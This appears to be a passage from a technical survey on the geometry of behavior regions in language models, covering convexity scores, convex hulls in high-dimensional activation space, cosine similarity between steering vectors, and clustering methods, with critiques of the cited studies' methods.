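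Gröger and colleagues suggest that a random change succeeds when it lands in the region that produces the behavior, so wider regions should be easier to hit. Their own random search fits this explanation, with success rates of 0% in the narrowest quarter of regions and 3%, 10% and 17% in the successively wider quarters. In the eight models where the search found anything, the rank correlation between width and the share of successful noisy models was 0.43 over 72 model-behavior pairs. Over all 18 models it was 0.27, which is the fairer figure because leaving out the other ten models also leaves out wide regions where the search failed.

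The fixed threshold for success, a gain of 0.10, may explain part of the correlation. For the grumpy critic, 0.10 is more than half of what a trained adapter gains (0.19). The three behaviors with the narrowest regions all have small trained gains, so the search had to reach a larger fraction of the trained gain on them. Requiring the same fraction for every behavior would be a better test.

The noisy models also only partly resemble shift adapters. On grade-school math problems, the activation changes in successful noisy models had a median cosine similarity of 0.23 with those of a trained adapter. Shift adapters trained to reproduce the noisy models' answers kept 48% of those models' improvement, compared with 92% when the answers came from a trained shift adapter.

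A high density of solutions means that working weights fill much of the neighborhood, but they could form one connected region or thousands of separate ones. Gan and Isola's maps show many peaks of accuracy around the larger models, but they flatten billions of dimensions into two, so peaks that look separate could be connected, and neighboring ones could be far apart. Testing weights along the line between two successful noisy models would help show whether they are connected. Random changes are almost perpendicular in so many dimensions, so the midpoint would contain each change at only half strength, and a high score there would be good evidence of a wide connected region.

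## Are behavior regions convex, and what can a convex hull show?

Convexity is a claim about every pair of points in a region, so a flat line between two adapters or two networks is evidence about only one pair. In a July 2025 *Nature Communications* study, Tětková and colleagues tested many pairs in several kinds of network and averaged the results. They drew on the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors's proposal that natural human concepts form convex regions in a mental space. Convexity would help a learner, because anything between two examples of a concept would also be an example. Convex regions also arise easily, since sorting things by their nearest prototype always gives each prototype a convex region.

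### Two scores for convexity

Both scores apply to a model that sorts inputs into classes, such as news topics.

The *Euclidean score* is a segment test on activations. Tětková and colleagues took two inputs that the model assigns to the same class and recorded their activations at one layer. They then fed ten equally spaced points on the line between the two activations through the remaining layers. The score is the share of these points that the model still assigns to that class, averaged over many pairs.

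The *graph score* uses only activations that real inputs produce. The researchers linked each activation to its 10 nearest neighbors, regardless of class, and found the shortest route along these links between two activations of the same class. The score is the share of intermediate activations on the route that belong to that class, again averaged over many pairs. A pair scores 1 if its activations are directly linked and 0 if no route connects them.

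The Euclidean score therefore concerns an output region, but one defined by points having the same label rather than nearly the same output. The graph score comes closer to measuring the observed region, because it uses only points in the sample.

The Euclidean and graph scores can disagree completely. Suppose activations have two coordinates, and the model answers in French whenever the second is above 0. The sample has two French activations, at (0, 1) and (10, 1), and six English ones, at (0, −1), (2, −1), (4, −1), (6, −1), (8, −1) and (10, −1). Every point on the line segment between the French activations has a second coordinate of 1, so the Euclidean score is 1. To keep the example small, the graph links each activation to its 2 nearest neighbors. The French activations are too far apart to be linked directly, and the shortest path between them passes through four English ones. The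 graph score is therefore 0, even though the French region is a convex half-plane.

The opposite can happen on a ring. Suppose the model answers in French when an activation is between 4 and 6 units from the origin. The sample has 12 French activations evenly spaced on a circle of radius 5 and a tight clump of English ones in the middle. Each French activation's nearest neighbors are the next ones along the circle, so a route between two opposite French activations passes only through French activations, and the pair has a graph score of 1. On the straight line between them, only the outermost two of the ten points are French, so the Euclidean score is 0.2.

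Averaging also hides where the failures are. A Euclidean score of 0.8 could mean that four out of five lines never leave the region, or that every line leaves it for two of its ten points.

### Convexity at the last layer

At the last layer, the Euclidean score is always 100%, whatever the model has learned. The model gives class k the score

a_k(x) = w_k · x + b_k,

where x is the last activation, and w_k and b_k are trained weights. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities without changing their order, so the class with the highest score wins. Suppose class k beats class j at both x and y. Because the scores are linear,

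a_k(tx + (1 − t)y) = t a_k(x) + (1 − t) a_k(y) > t a_j(x) + (1 − t) a_j(y) = a_j(tx + (1 − t)y),

so k also beats j everywhere on the line between them. The same holds against every other class, and the region is convex. Only scores from earlier layers can reveal anything about training, and even those may rise toward the end partly because fewer nonlinear steps remain.

A language model's most likely next token is computed in the same way, with one class per token. *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes the resulting regions as a Laguerre-Voronoi diagram, which divides space into convex cells around weighted centers. With no constant terms b_k, the token with the highest w · x also has the lowest ‖x − w‖² − ‖w‖², since this equals ‖x‖² − 2w · x and ‖x‖² is the same for every token. Each token's vector w is therefore the center for its cell, and the weight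 subtracted from the squared distance is ‖w‖², which is larger for longer vectors.

A single token's region stays convex if the criterion is a minimum probability instead of first place. The probability of token k is at least λ exactly when

Σ exp(a_j(x) − a_k(x)) ≤ 1/λ − 1,

where the sum runs over all other tokens j. The left side is a convex function of x, and the points where a convex function stays below a fixed value form a convex set.

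The proof doesn't extend to most behaviors, because they involve many tokens. At the last layer, the region for French is a union of cells, one for each possible first token. That union isn't convex in the earlier example, where the average of two French adapters begins with "The". Other behaviors consist of avoiding a token. If refusals always began with "Sorry", the region for complying would be everything outside that token's convex cell. That region would usually not be convex, although a path between two points in it could probably go around the cell.

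### Topics in a small encoder

For text, Tětková and colleagues used the base version of RoBERTa, an encoder (a model that reads text but doesn't write it) with 12 layers and 768 numbers per activation. The task was to identify the topic of each of about 18,000 posts from 20 internet newsgroups. With RoBERTa frozen and only a linear layer trained on top, accuracy was 60%. Fine-tuning the whole model raised it to about 69%.

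Before fine-tuning, the graph score stayed roughly level across layers, while the Euclidean score rose sharply in the second half of the network. Fine-tuning increased convexity, as it generally did for the other kinds of data. In a model trained on images of blood cells, for example, the graph score reached 78.4% before fine-tuning and 98.9% after.

To get a baseline for the graph score, the researchers assigned the labels at random and computed the score again. With C classes of similar size, each stop on a route then has about a 1/C chance of belonging to the right class. The table gives this baseline for the pretrained models. It also gives R² values from the *Supplementary Materials* of the published version. R² is the share of the variation in a class's accuracy after fine-tuning that is explained by a straight-line fit to its earlier graph score.

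| Data | Classes | Random-label baseline | R² with later accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 1,000 | 0.13% | 0.072 |
| Newsgroup posts | 20 | 5.13% | 0.121 |
| Spoken digits | 10 | 9.15% | 0.008 |
| Blood cells | 8 | 12.74% | 0.183 |
| Human activity | 4 | 25.05% | 0.690 |
| All together | – | – | 0.268 |

All the measured scores were well above these baselines. But any labeling that gives neighboring activations the same label will beat random labels. A score above 5% for newsgroup posts shows that posts on one topic tend to be near each other, which is much weaker than convexity. The baselines are still useful for comparing data with different numbers of classes. For clusters of images, the researchers rescaled a score s to (s − 1/C) / (1 − 1/C), where C is the number of classes. On that scale, a raw score of 0.62 becomes 0.60 with 20 classes but only 0.49 with 4.

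*Peeking inside AI brains* (Jensen, 2025), a news article from the Technical University of Denmark, reports that the more convex a model's regions are, the better it will learn a specialist task, but the table supports a weaker claim. Convexity explains 12% of the variation in later accuracy among newsgroup topics, and the high figure for human activity comes from only four classes. The pooled figure may partly reflect differences between the data sets, since the score depends on the number of classes. In image models, *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) found that convexity correlates with agreement with human judgments.

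The two convexity scores had a correlation of 0.57 (± 0.04) over all the data. But the researchers saw no particular correlation in the pretrained text model, which they attribute to disconnected decision regions. This explanation can't hold at the last layer, where every decision region is convex and therefore connected. A low graph score there must come from how the posts are spread within and around the region, as in the half-plane example.

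### From topics to behaviors in a chat model

RoBERTa had to assign every activation one of 20 topics, with no "none of these" option. Even if the activation at the midpoint of a line would make a chat model write nonsense, the classifier still assigns it a topic, which may well be the right one. The Euclidean score could then stay high where no coherent behavior exists. Classifying a topic is also a single decision about existing text, whereas a refusal or an answer in French depends on many tokens that the model writes in sequence.

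The effect of fine-tuning probably carries over better to chat models, because they also go through supervised training on the behaviors in question. Gröger and colleagues' intervention regions grew most during that stage, although a larger region isn't necessarily more convex.

*A Navigable Manifold of Hypothesized Consciousness-Spectrum States in Language Model Representations* (2026) applies a graph score to models that turn a whole text into one vector. It sorts texts into seven tiers, from "Collapse" to "Unity", and measures how much the shortest routes between texts in the same tier stay inside that tier. With 10 neighbors per text, the scores ranged from 0.695 to 0.951 across three models. Using 30 neighbors raised all 21 scores, by up to 0.09, probably because extra links make routes shorter. Tětková and colleagues had found that using anywhere from 3 to 20 neighbors made little difference,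 but they tested this on images. A graph score for a behavior should therefore come with results for several numbers of neighbors.

The Euclidean score would need changes to work for a behavior like refusal. Researchers could mix the activations from pairs of refused requests, put each mixture back into the model, let the model write a full answer, and count how many answers are still refusals. They should count garbled answers separately. They would also have to decide which of the two requests to keep in the context. Topic classification with a single pooled activation may avoid this problem.

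### Which points are inside a convex hull?

Instead of testing lines, a researcher can take all the activations known to go with a behavior and look at their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them. A new activation z is in the hull of x₁, …, x_N if it is a weighted average of them, that is, if there are weights α₁, …, α_N with

α_i ≥ 0, Σ α_i = 1 and Σ α_i x_i = z.

This is a linear program, a standard type of problem with fast solvers. The solver either finds suitable weights, which shows that z is inside, or proves that none exist. For the triangle with corners (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), the point (1, 1) has weights ½, ¼ and ¼. The point (3, 3) would need weights of ¾ on each of the last two corners, which add up to more than 1, so it is outside. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) uses this test to separate new data inside the hull of the training data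 from new data outside it.

Every point outside a hull has a flat boundary between it and the hull. The line where the coordinates add up to 5 separates (3, 3) from the triangle, because 3 + 3 is 6 and no point in the triangle has a sum above 4. In activation space, a linear probe defines such a boundary. An activation is therefore outside the hull exactly when some linear probe would flag the whole sample but not that activation.

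### Why hulls are nearly empty in high dimension

Two points span a line, three span a plane, and 1,000 activations span at most 999 dimensions. Their convex hull therefore has no volume in Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096-dimensional activation space, where a hull needs at least 4,097 points to have volume. A new activation that varies freely in all 4,096 dimensions has probability zero of landing in the hull, even if it comes from the same kind of text as the other 1,000.

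Even then, it contains very little. Its center is the easiest point to enclose, and *Wendel's theorem*, which James Wendel proved in 1962, gives the exact chance. Draw N independent points in d dimensions from a continuous distribution that is symmetric about the origin. The probability that their hull misses the origin is

2^−(N−1) · Σ C(N − 1, k), with k from 0 to d − 1,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This is also the chance of getting fewer than d heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. When N = 2d, there are 2d − 1 tosses, and "fewer than d heads" is exactly as likely as "at least d heads", so the chance is ½. In 4,096 dimensions, a sample needs 8,192 points to have an even chance of surrounding its own center. The change is abrupt: the chance is about 2% with 8,000 points and about 99% with 8,400.

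A typical point is much harder to enclose than the center. Suppose we draw the sample points and a new point uniformly from a d-dimensional ball of radius 1. For each sample point x_i, take the smaller ball whose diameter runs from the origin to x_i. Together, these smaller balls cover the sample's convex hull. If some z in the hull were outside all of them, z · (z − x_i) would be positive for every i. But z is a weighted average of the x_i, and averaging these numbers with the same weights gives z · (z − z) = 0. Each smaller ball has a radius of at most 1/2, so it fills at most 1/2^d of the large ball. The hull of N points therefore fills at most N/2^d of the large ball, and the probability that it contains the new point is no higher than that. In 30 dimensions, the hull of a million points fills less than 0.1% of the ball. In 4,096 dimensions, filling half the ball would take more than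 10^1,232 points.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, drew attention to this problem in machine learning. They argued that in more than 100 dimensions, new data almost never lie inside the hull of the training set. This was their definition of lying "between" training examples, which many researchers had assumed was why networks do well on new data. By the theorem they rely on, the chance that a new point lies inside the hull falls to zero as d grows if the sample has fewer than about 2^(d/2)/d points. They also state that a larger sample is enough to bring the chance to one. The volume bound above rules this out, but their main conclusion doesn't depend on it.

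They also checked real images, using the 512-dimensional activations of ResNet-18, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. They kept only 10, 20 or 30 randomly chosen dimensions. The table shows the share of test images inside the hull of the training images.

| Images | 10 dimensions | 20 dimensions | 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR (small photographs) | 92% | 21% | 0% |
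| ImageNet (photographs) | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Even with a million training images, almost no ImageNet test image was inside their convex hull in 30 dimensions. ResNet-18 classifies such images reasonably well, so being outside the hull is not evidence that a model will fail.

Activations may vary along far fewer directions than they have coordinates, but this reduces the number of samples needed for a new one to fall inside their convex hull only if the variation is flat. In another experiment, Balestriero and colleagues found that this number depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data. A one-dimensional curve that winds through all d dimensions still needs a number of samples exponential in d. Even on a circle, no point lies in the convex hull of other points on the circle.

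Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disagreed about which space to use. He compressed the 128-number activations of small image classifiers with an autoencoder, a network that squeezes data through a few numbers and reconstructs it. Four or eight numbers were enough to keep the classifiers' accuracy, and most test images were inside the training hull in that compressed space. The autoencoder can straighten a curved surface, so these results don't contradict those of Balestriero and colleagues. They also don't show that averaging activations is safe, because a straight line in the compressed space may be a curve among the activations. Balestriero and colleagues also warn that compression can make points outside a hull appear to be inside it. They used eight popular methods to reduce the corners of a high-dimensional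 cube to two dimensions. No corner of the cube is in the hull of the others, but all eight methods lost this information.

Bonnasse-Gahot also found that distance from the training examples predicts accuracy better than hull membership does. A point can be just outside the hull and very close to an example, or well inside the hull and far from every example.

### Hulls of words, attention outputs and texts

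In a language model's output layer, hull membership limits which tokens the model can rank first. The model scores each token by taking the dot product of its output vector and the last activation h. If a token's vector p is inside the convex hull of the other tokens' vectors x_i, then p is a weighted average of them, p = Σ α_i x_i. Its score, h · p = Σ α_i (h · x_i), is the same weighted average of the other tokens' scores, so it can't exceed the highest of them. The token therefore never comes first for any text, and its convex cell at the last layer is empty.

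In *Stolen Probability*, Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020) looked for such words in small language models with 50 to 200 dimensions. In one model with 50 dimensions, they classified 6,155 words as interior. The 500 most probable of these had an average peak probability of 0.004%, compared with 44.3% for the 500 most probable other words. Their method was approximate, and they set its tolerance so that at least 1,000 words per model would count as interior, which makes the counts hard to interpret. Words classified as interior often had short vectors, which lie near the center. Wendel's theorem suggests an explanation, since as points are added, a hull encloses its center long before it encloses typical points.

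Two years later, Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez replaced the approximation with an exact linear program in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022). The program either finds an activation that puts a given token first or proves that none exists. They ran it on the tokens for which a faster search had found no such activation. Of 150 models, 13 had tokens that can never come first. All 13 were translation models, and the tokens were rare and mostly noise. None of the seven language models had any. With 256 to 1,024 dimensions, nearly every token's vector seems to lie outside the convex hull of the others.

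For each token, an attention head averages vectors from other tokens, called value vectors, with positive weights that add up to 1, so its output is always in their convex hull. In *MANAR*, Jahshan, Ben Ishay and Yavits (2026) built a version of attention that also mixes in vectors from a trained memory. They sampled 10,000 outputs per layer in language, image and speech models and used a linear program to test whether each was in the hull of the input values. Often more than 50% were outside it. They connect this to "creative synthesis", but note that the test doesn't directly measure creativity.

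The result needs a comparison with random memory vectors, which Jahshan and colleagues don't report. A head typically works in 64 dimensions, where the convex hull of a few hundred value vectors probably contains their center but few typical points, so almost any sizable addition could push an output outside. The share of outputs that stay inside may be more surprising. They could stay inside because the memory contributes little to them or because averaging keeps them near the center.

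Ordinary attention doesn't guarantee one convex region for a collection of texts. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), a study of an image model, notes that if attention selects separate groups of tokens for different kinds of input, the possible outputs can form separate convex polytopes rather than one connected region.

Wang and Spitz (2024), in *Quantifying the Risks of Tool-assisted Rephrasing to Linguistic Diversity*, used a hull's volume to measure variety. They had writing assistants and language models rephrase 819 paragraphs, then compared the hulls of the word activations before and after. A paragraph has fewer words than an activation has dimensions, so its hull has no volume in the full space. They therefore reduced the activations to 8 dimensions before measuring volume. The volumes varied widely and showed little consistent change after rephrasing.

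Even in 8 dimensions, a hull that becomes 10% wider in every direction more than doubles in volume (1.1⁸ = 2.14). One unusual word can also extend the hull a long way, and fewer words generally give a smaller hull. The language model Flan-T5 shortened the texts by about 25%, so a smaller hull might reflect only their length. Comparisons of hull volume between two behaviors should use equal numbers of activations.

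### Testing a behavior with a hull

A convex hull can't show whether a behavior's region has gaps, because the hull is always a single convex piece. If the region consists of two separate clumps, the hull covers the space between them too, as a linear probe does. Concluding that a point in the hull will produce the behavior, such as French output, assumes that the region is convex, which the test was supposed to establish.

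A point outside the hull is just as hard to interpret. In 4,096 dimensions, a steered activation will almost certainly be outside the hull of 1,000 natural French activations, but so will the next natural French activation. The test therefore needs held-out activations of the same behavior as a control. If those are all outside too, the test can't distinguish steered activations from natural ones. A distance to the nearest neighbors, like the ratio Gröger and colleagues used, still works in that case.

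Separate hulls for two behaviors can also be misleading. A linear probe can perfectly separate refusal and compliance activations if their hulls don't overlap, but it can often separate randomly labeled activations too. If we flip the sign of every activation labeled "compliance", a probe with its boundary through the origin separates the labels exactly when all the resulting points are on one side of that boundary. With random labels, Wendel's formula also gives the chance of this, which is ½ when N = 2d. In Llama-3.1-8B, such a probe would have an even chance of perfectly separating 8,192 activations with meaningless labels. Separation is evidence of a difference between the behaviors only if the sample is much larger than that, or if the probe also works on new activations.

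Hulls are more useful as a source of points to test. Researchers could mix several working vectors with random weights and score the behavior that each mixture produces. One clear failure would prove that the region isn't convex, even if the behavior held along every line between two of the vectors. If every mixture worked, that would be weaker evidence for convexity, because the hull of ten French adapters has only 9 dimensions in a space of 131,072. Gröger and colleagues may already have the data for a small version of this test in their maps of planes based on four trained states. The French region was a bounded island on those maps, but it could still contain the whole area between the four states. Checking that area would show whether mixtures of the states keep the behavior, at least where the states lie close to the plane.

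## Does low cosine similarity or a separate cluster mean a separate region?

If two French steering vectors point in very different directions, or refusals form two clusters, that may suggest the behavior has several regions. Both checks are faster than a segment test, which takes many runs of the model. Researchers can compute the angle between two vectors instantly, and they can cluster recorded activations without running the model again.

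To judge the angle between two directions, we need to know the angles random directions form. If we rotate the axes so that one of two random directions lies along the first axis, their cosine is the first coordinate of the other direction's unit vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d and a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√d. In 4,096 dimensions, random cosines therefore average 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.016.

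The lowest cosine between two shift adapters for the same behavior is 0.13, which is small but far above chance. It is about 8 times the standard deviation of cosines between random vectors for a single layer of that model, and 47 times the standard deviation for a whole adapter, which has 131,072 numbers.

This yardstick assumes that every direction is equally likely. If vectors vary more along some directions than others, the spread is about 1/√D, with

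D = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²,

where λ_i is the variance along the i-th principal component. If 60 directions shared all the variance equally, the spread would be 0.13, and a cosine of 0.13 at one layer would mean nothing. Over 32 such layers, D would be 1,920 and the spread 0.023, so 0.13 would still be well above chance for a whole adapter. A better control would be the cosine between vectors for unrelated behaviors, made in the same way.

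### A shared mean

Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors from the origin, so any component they share raises it. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0), gives (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1.

Activations have a large component in common. *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) measured this in UniAR, a model that generates both text and images. At the middle layers, the cosine similarity was about 0.75 between two random activations from the same medium and 0.65 between a text activation and an image activation. A cosine similarity of 0.7 between two refusals would therefore not show that refusals have anything special in common.

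The mean to subtract should come from a large background sample, not from the vectors being compared. Any two different vectors have a cosine of −1 after their own mean is subtracted, as in the example above. For n vectors with equal lengths after centering, the average pairwise cosine is always −1/(n − 1), so three such trained states would average −0.5 whatever their geometry.

Steering vectors made from differences don't have this problem, because the mean m cancels: (a − m) − (b − m) = a − b. Zeng and colleagues compared activations and steering vectors separately. After centering, the average activation for happy images was more than ten times closer to the average for sad images than to the average for happy sentences. But the happy–sad vectors from text and images had a cosine of 0.47. For five of the eight concepts tested, the cosine was between 0.14 and 0.60, compared with a random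 spread of 0.03.

Vectors from one medium also worked on the other. At UniAR's middle layers, text vectors had on average 84% of the effect of image vectors on images, and image vectors had 74% of the effect of text vectors on text. So although the activations for happiness form two distant clusters, one direction makes both text and images happier. The usable strengths differed greatly between text and images, so a single vector of fixed length might not work for both.

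Across three models, cosine similarity predicted this transfer only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.38. In UniAR, the near–far vectors from text and images had a cosine similarity of about 0. Averaged over all three models, near–far vectors kept 93% of their effect when transferred from text to images and 82% from images to text.

### The null-space argument

In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that a behavior can't single out one steering vector in the first place. Let o(h) be the model's scores for every possible next token, given an activation h. For a small push αv, the scores change almost linearly:

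o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv,

where J, the Jacobian, is the matrix of the scores' rates of change. Suppose a vector n has Jn = 0. Then J(v + n) = Jv, so v + n has the same effect as v. All vectors with Jn = 0 form the null space of J, and adding any of them to v gives another vector that works equally well.

If this argument is right, vectors with low cosine similarity can lie in a single region. When Jv = Jw, the effect stays the same along the line between v and w, for the same reason as in the slab model. The vectors with this effect form a flat, convex set, like the slab but with more directions held fixed.

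The evidence for a large null space is weak, though. Venkatesh and Kurapath recorded activations on 200 prompts and counted the directions in which these varied noticeably, rather than measuring J. They found 57 to 63 such directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 116 to 139 in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. A direction in which activations rarely vary could still strongly affect the output, and they acknowledge that they did not verify the link between variation and effect. Also, 200 activations can vary along at most 199 directions, so if they recorded one activation per prompt, this method would assign at least 95% of Llama's 4,096 dimensions to the null space regardless of how the model used them.

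The published null-space shares of 86% to 94% also seem to be miscalculated. They match the counts divided by 1,000, but dividing by the models' actual dimensions gives about 98% to 99% for Llama and 93% to 94% for Qwen.

### How long was the added vector?

The main experiment tested the argument by adding a random perpendicular vector to a steering vector. For each of five traits, such as formality and politeness, Venkatesh and Kurapath averaged the activation differences over 50 pairs of prompts to get a steering vector, v. They then steered the model on 100 new prompts, first with v and then with v plus the random vector. Classifiers scored the trait in the answers. The scores differed by an average of about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, and the researchers count anything below 0.2 as negligible.

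The random vector had length 1, but the paper doesn't give the length of v. Steering vectors of this kind can be much longer. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (Popp, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports lengths of 13 to 15 in another model, Qwen3-4B. Adding one unit at right angles to a vector of length 14 turns it by only about 4 degrees, which would probably not matter.

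A supplementary test added a perpendicular vector as long as v, and this changed the output. The added vector moved the next-token scores 0.54 to 0.84 times as far as steering itself had in Llama, and 0.85 to 1.05 times as far in Qwen. A vector in the null space would not have moved them.

Venkatesh and Kurapath draw the opposite conclusion from the same data. They divide the change from adding the perpendicular vector by the change from replacing v with a random vector of equal length, and get ratios of 0.47 to 0.73. But replacing v both removes its effect and adds the random vector's. If the two effects are roughly at right angles, their sizes combine by Pythagoras's theorem, so two equal effects would give a ratio of 1/√2, or 0.71, even if the null space were empty. For formality in Llama, the separate effects were 119 and 64, which predicts a combined change of 135, close to the measured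 137.

Different token scores don't necessarily mean a different trait, and shift adapters tolerated large sideways pushes. Many vectors may well share one effect, but the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence from the adapters.

### Vectors from two methods

Venkatesh and Kurapath found much wider angles when they compared v with the first principal component of activations from the same prompts. The cosines ranged from −0.54 to +0.32 across the five traits and two models, but trait scores under the two vectors differed by at most about 0.25 standard deviations.

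Two vectors that did nothing would also give equal scores, and Venkatesh and Kurapath don't compare the principal-component vector with no steering. They also don't explain how they chose that vector's sign, which is arbitrary because a principal component defines a line but not a direction along it. Reversing the sign would turn the cosine of −0.54, which they treat as their most striking case, into +0.54.

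It is also unclear whether a linear argument holds at the strengths people use, because the approximation's error grows with the square of the strength. Reportedly, v and v plus the random vector gave similar trait scores at strengths up to 3. But if v is much longer than the random vector, the two are nearly the same vector at every strength, so similar scores would be weak evidence that the response is linear. A purely linear response also has no upper limit, whereas French adapters lost most of their effect at twice the trained strength. If a behavior has separate regions, they come from the curvature that the linear formula leaves out.

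### Near-perpendicular vectors that seem to work

Two other studies compared vectors at nearly right angles and did include an unsteered model. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a cue toward a wrong answer, such as the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor. They built four kinds of vectors meant to make the model mention the cue in its written reasoning, two by averaging activation differences and two by gradient descent.

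On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the averaged and optimized vectors had cosines between −0.04 and 0.04 in all three models, and their effects were similar. But in Gemma-3 12B, the only model that steering reliably changed, the averaged vector raised the share of answers mentioning the cue by only 0.06 ± 0.09, so both kinds of vector may have had no effect in that test. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, all four methods had a clear effect, raising the share by 0.24 to 0.28, but Nguyen and colleagues don't report the cosines between those four vectors.

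They also found that a vector from a third set of questions, BBH, worked on MMLU although its cosine with the MMLU vector was 0.04. The BBH vector is added at layer 3 and the MMLU vector at layer 10. The layers in between could turn the BBH vector into something much like the MMLU vector, so this low cosine is weak evidence about directions at any one layer.

Alignment between vectors did not guarantee a steering effect either. In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors from different question sets had cosine similarities of 0.30 to 0.64, but steering had almost no effect on two of the three sets.

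Popp and colleagues wanted a model to write scientific abstracts in the style of a given author. They computed one vector per layer from the difference between the author's abstracts and the model's own neutral versions. They also trained a network to predict a useful vector from three abstracts. At the three layers compared, the average cosine between the two vectors ranged from −0.03 to −0.05, close to the spread of 0.02 for random vectors.

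A classifier attributed 34.5% of abstracts to the right author with the first method and 35.0% with the second. Without steering, the figure was 31.0%, because the topic alone is enough to identify many authors. With 203 authors, these percentages correspond to 70, 71 and 63 abstracts, so the first method added only seven correct attributions and the second only eight. On another 328 authors, the gains were 3.3 and 5.5 percentage points. Both methods improved accuracy in both groups, but the gains are too small to show that the two vectors work equally well.

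Popp and colleagues also note that they lack a control for author-specific style. Both vectors may simply make the text sound more human. Two directions would still produce the same effect, though not the one the experiment was designed to produce.

In both studies, the low cosines are between averaged vectors and trained ones. The vectors built from worked examples were also almost perpendicular to shift adapters. An averaged vector includes everything that differs between two collections of text, whether or not it affects the behavior. Training also adds components that don't affect the behavior. Popp and colleagues found that their averaged vectors concentrated their length in relatively few coordinates, while the predicted ones spread it about as evenly as random vectors. Two vectors could therefore share a small useful component and still have a cosine near 0.

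### Agreement within one vector

A steering vector is an average of activation differences, one from each matched pair of prompts. Joschka Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how well these differences agree in Llama 2-7B-Chat, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about behavior and personality. Steering worked better when the differences agreed, and it was more reliable when the positive and negative activations were better separated along the steering direction.

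Braun then varied the style of the training prompts in seven ways. The resulting vectors for the same behavior pointed in different directions but performed similarly overall, and they tended to do well or poorly on the same sets among the 36. Agreement among the training examples seems to be a better guide to how well steering will work than agreement between the finished vectors.

*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between separation and steering quality over 50 behaviors. This is compatible with the previous result because the paper measured separation by the size of the difference between positive and negative activations, which can be large even when the examples are inconsistent with one another.

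Low cosine similarity between the differences isn't enough to tell whether there are several regions. Suppose the differences all have length 1 and an average pairwise cosine of 0.25. They could share one direction, with unrelated noise added to each, so that nearly every pair has a cosine of 0.25. Or they could form four equal groups, each perpendicular to the others, so that a quarter of the pairs have a cosine of 1 and the rest 0. The average of many differences has length 0.5 in both cases, but a histogram of the pairwise cosines would distinguish them. Even four clear groups of directions could belong to one region, because a vector between two of them might still produce the behavior.

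### Choosing the number of clusters

The mixture that Shafran and colleagues fitted to activations is a *mixture of factor analyzers*. It describes each activation as

x = μ_k + W_k z + ε,

where μ_k is the center of cloud k, the 10 columns of W_k are its main directions of variation, z holds the position along them, and ε is noise. The probability density of all activations is

p(x) = Σ π_k N(x | μ_k, W_k W_kᵀ + Ψ),

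a weighted sum of K Gaussian clouds, with Ψ as the variance of the noise. For any activation, the fitted model gives the probability that it belongs to each cloud.

Shafran and colleagues trained mixtures of K components, with K set to 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000, each on 100 million activations. They found starting centers with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of K centers. K-means will divide even a uniform block of points into K parts.

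Shafran and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture may partly explain why Gemma's clouds tend to group single tokens while Llama's tend to group broad topics. Steering toward the cloud centers didn't consistently improve with larger K, and they suspect that the extra clouds mainly split broad concepts. If so, refusals could appear in eight clouds instead of two simply because K was larger.

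A mixture model can fit two components to activations that have no gap between them. For two equally weighted one-dimensional Gaussians with the same standard deviation σ, the combined density dips between the centers only if they are more than 2σ apart. At 1.5σ, it has a single peak. Researchers could check for a gap in the activations by computing the fitted density along the line between neighboring centers. This would not show whether the behavior disappears between them.

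### Counting pieces at every distance

Persistent homology does not require choosing K, because its zero-dimensional part gives the number of connected groups, β₀(ε), at every linking distance ε. *A Primer on Persistent Homology of Finite Metric Spaces* (2019) shows that this part is equivalent to single-linkage clustering, which repeatedly merges the two groups with the closest pair of points.

Six activations on a line, at 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 13, form six groups when ε is below 1. At ε = 1, they merge into {0, 1, 2}, {10, 11} and {13}. At ε = 2, the last two groups join, and at ε = 8 all six activations form one group. The number of groups stays at two from ε = 2 until ε = 8, by far its longest stretch at any value between one and six. *Clustering without clusters* (2026) uses such plateaus to distinguish real clusters from a continuum, where the number of groups falls smoothly.

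A few stray points can change the groups that single linkage finds. Adding activations at 4, 6 and 8 joins the whole line into one group at ε = 2, so three odd prompts could hide a gap between two dense clumps. Conversely, a sample with no prompts from the middle can create an apparent gap.

The method can also miss a real division when activations vary along many unrelated directions. Suppose two groups of activations have centers 10 units apart along one direction and vary by 1 unit along each of 4,096 directions. A linear probe would separate them almost perfectly. But two points from the same group are typically √8,192 = 90.5 units apart, and two from different groups √8,292 = 91.1. Individual distances vary by about 1 unit, which is more than the difference between those two figures, so the count shows no plateau at two. If the points varied along only 60 directions, the distances would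 be about 11 and 15, and the groups would be easy to tell apart.

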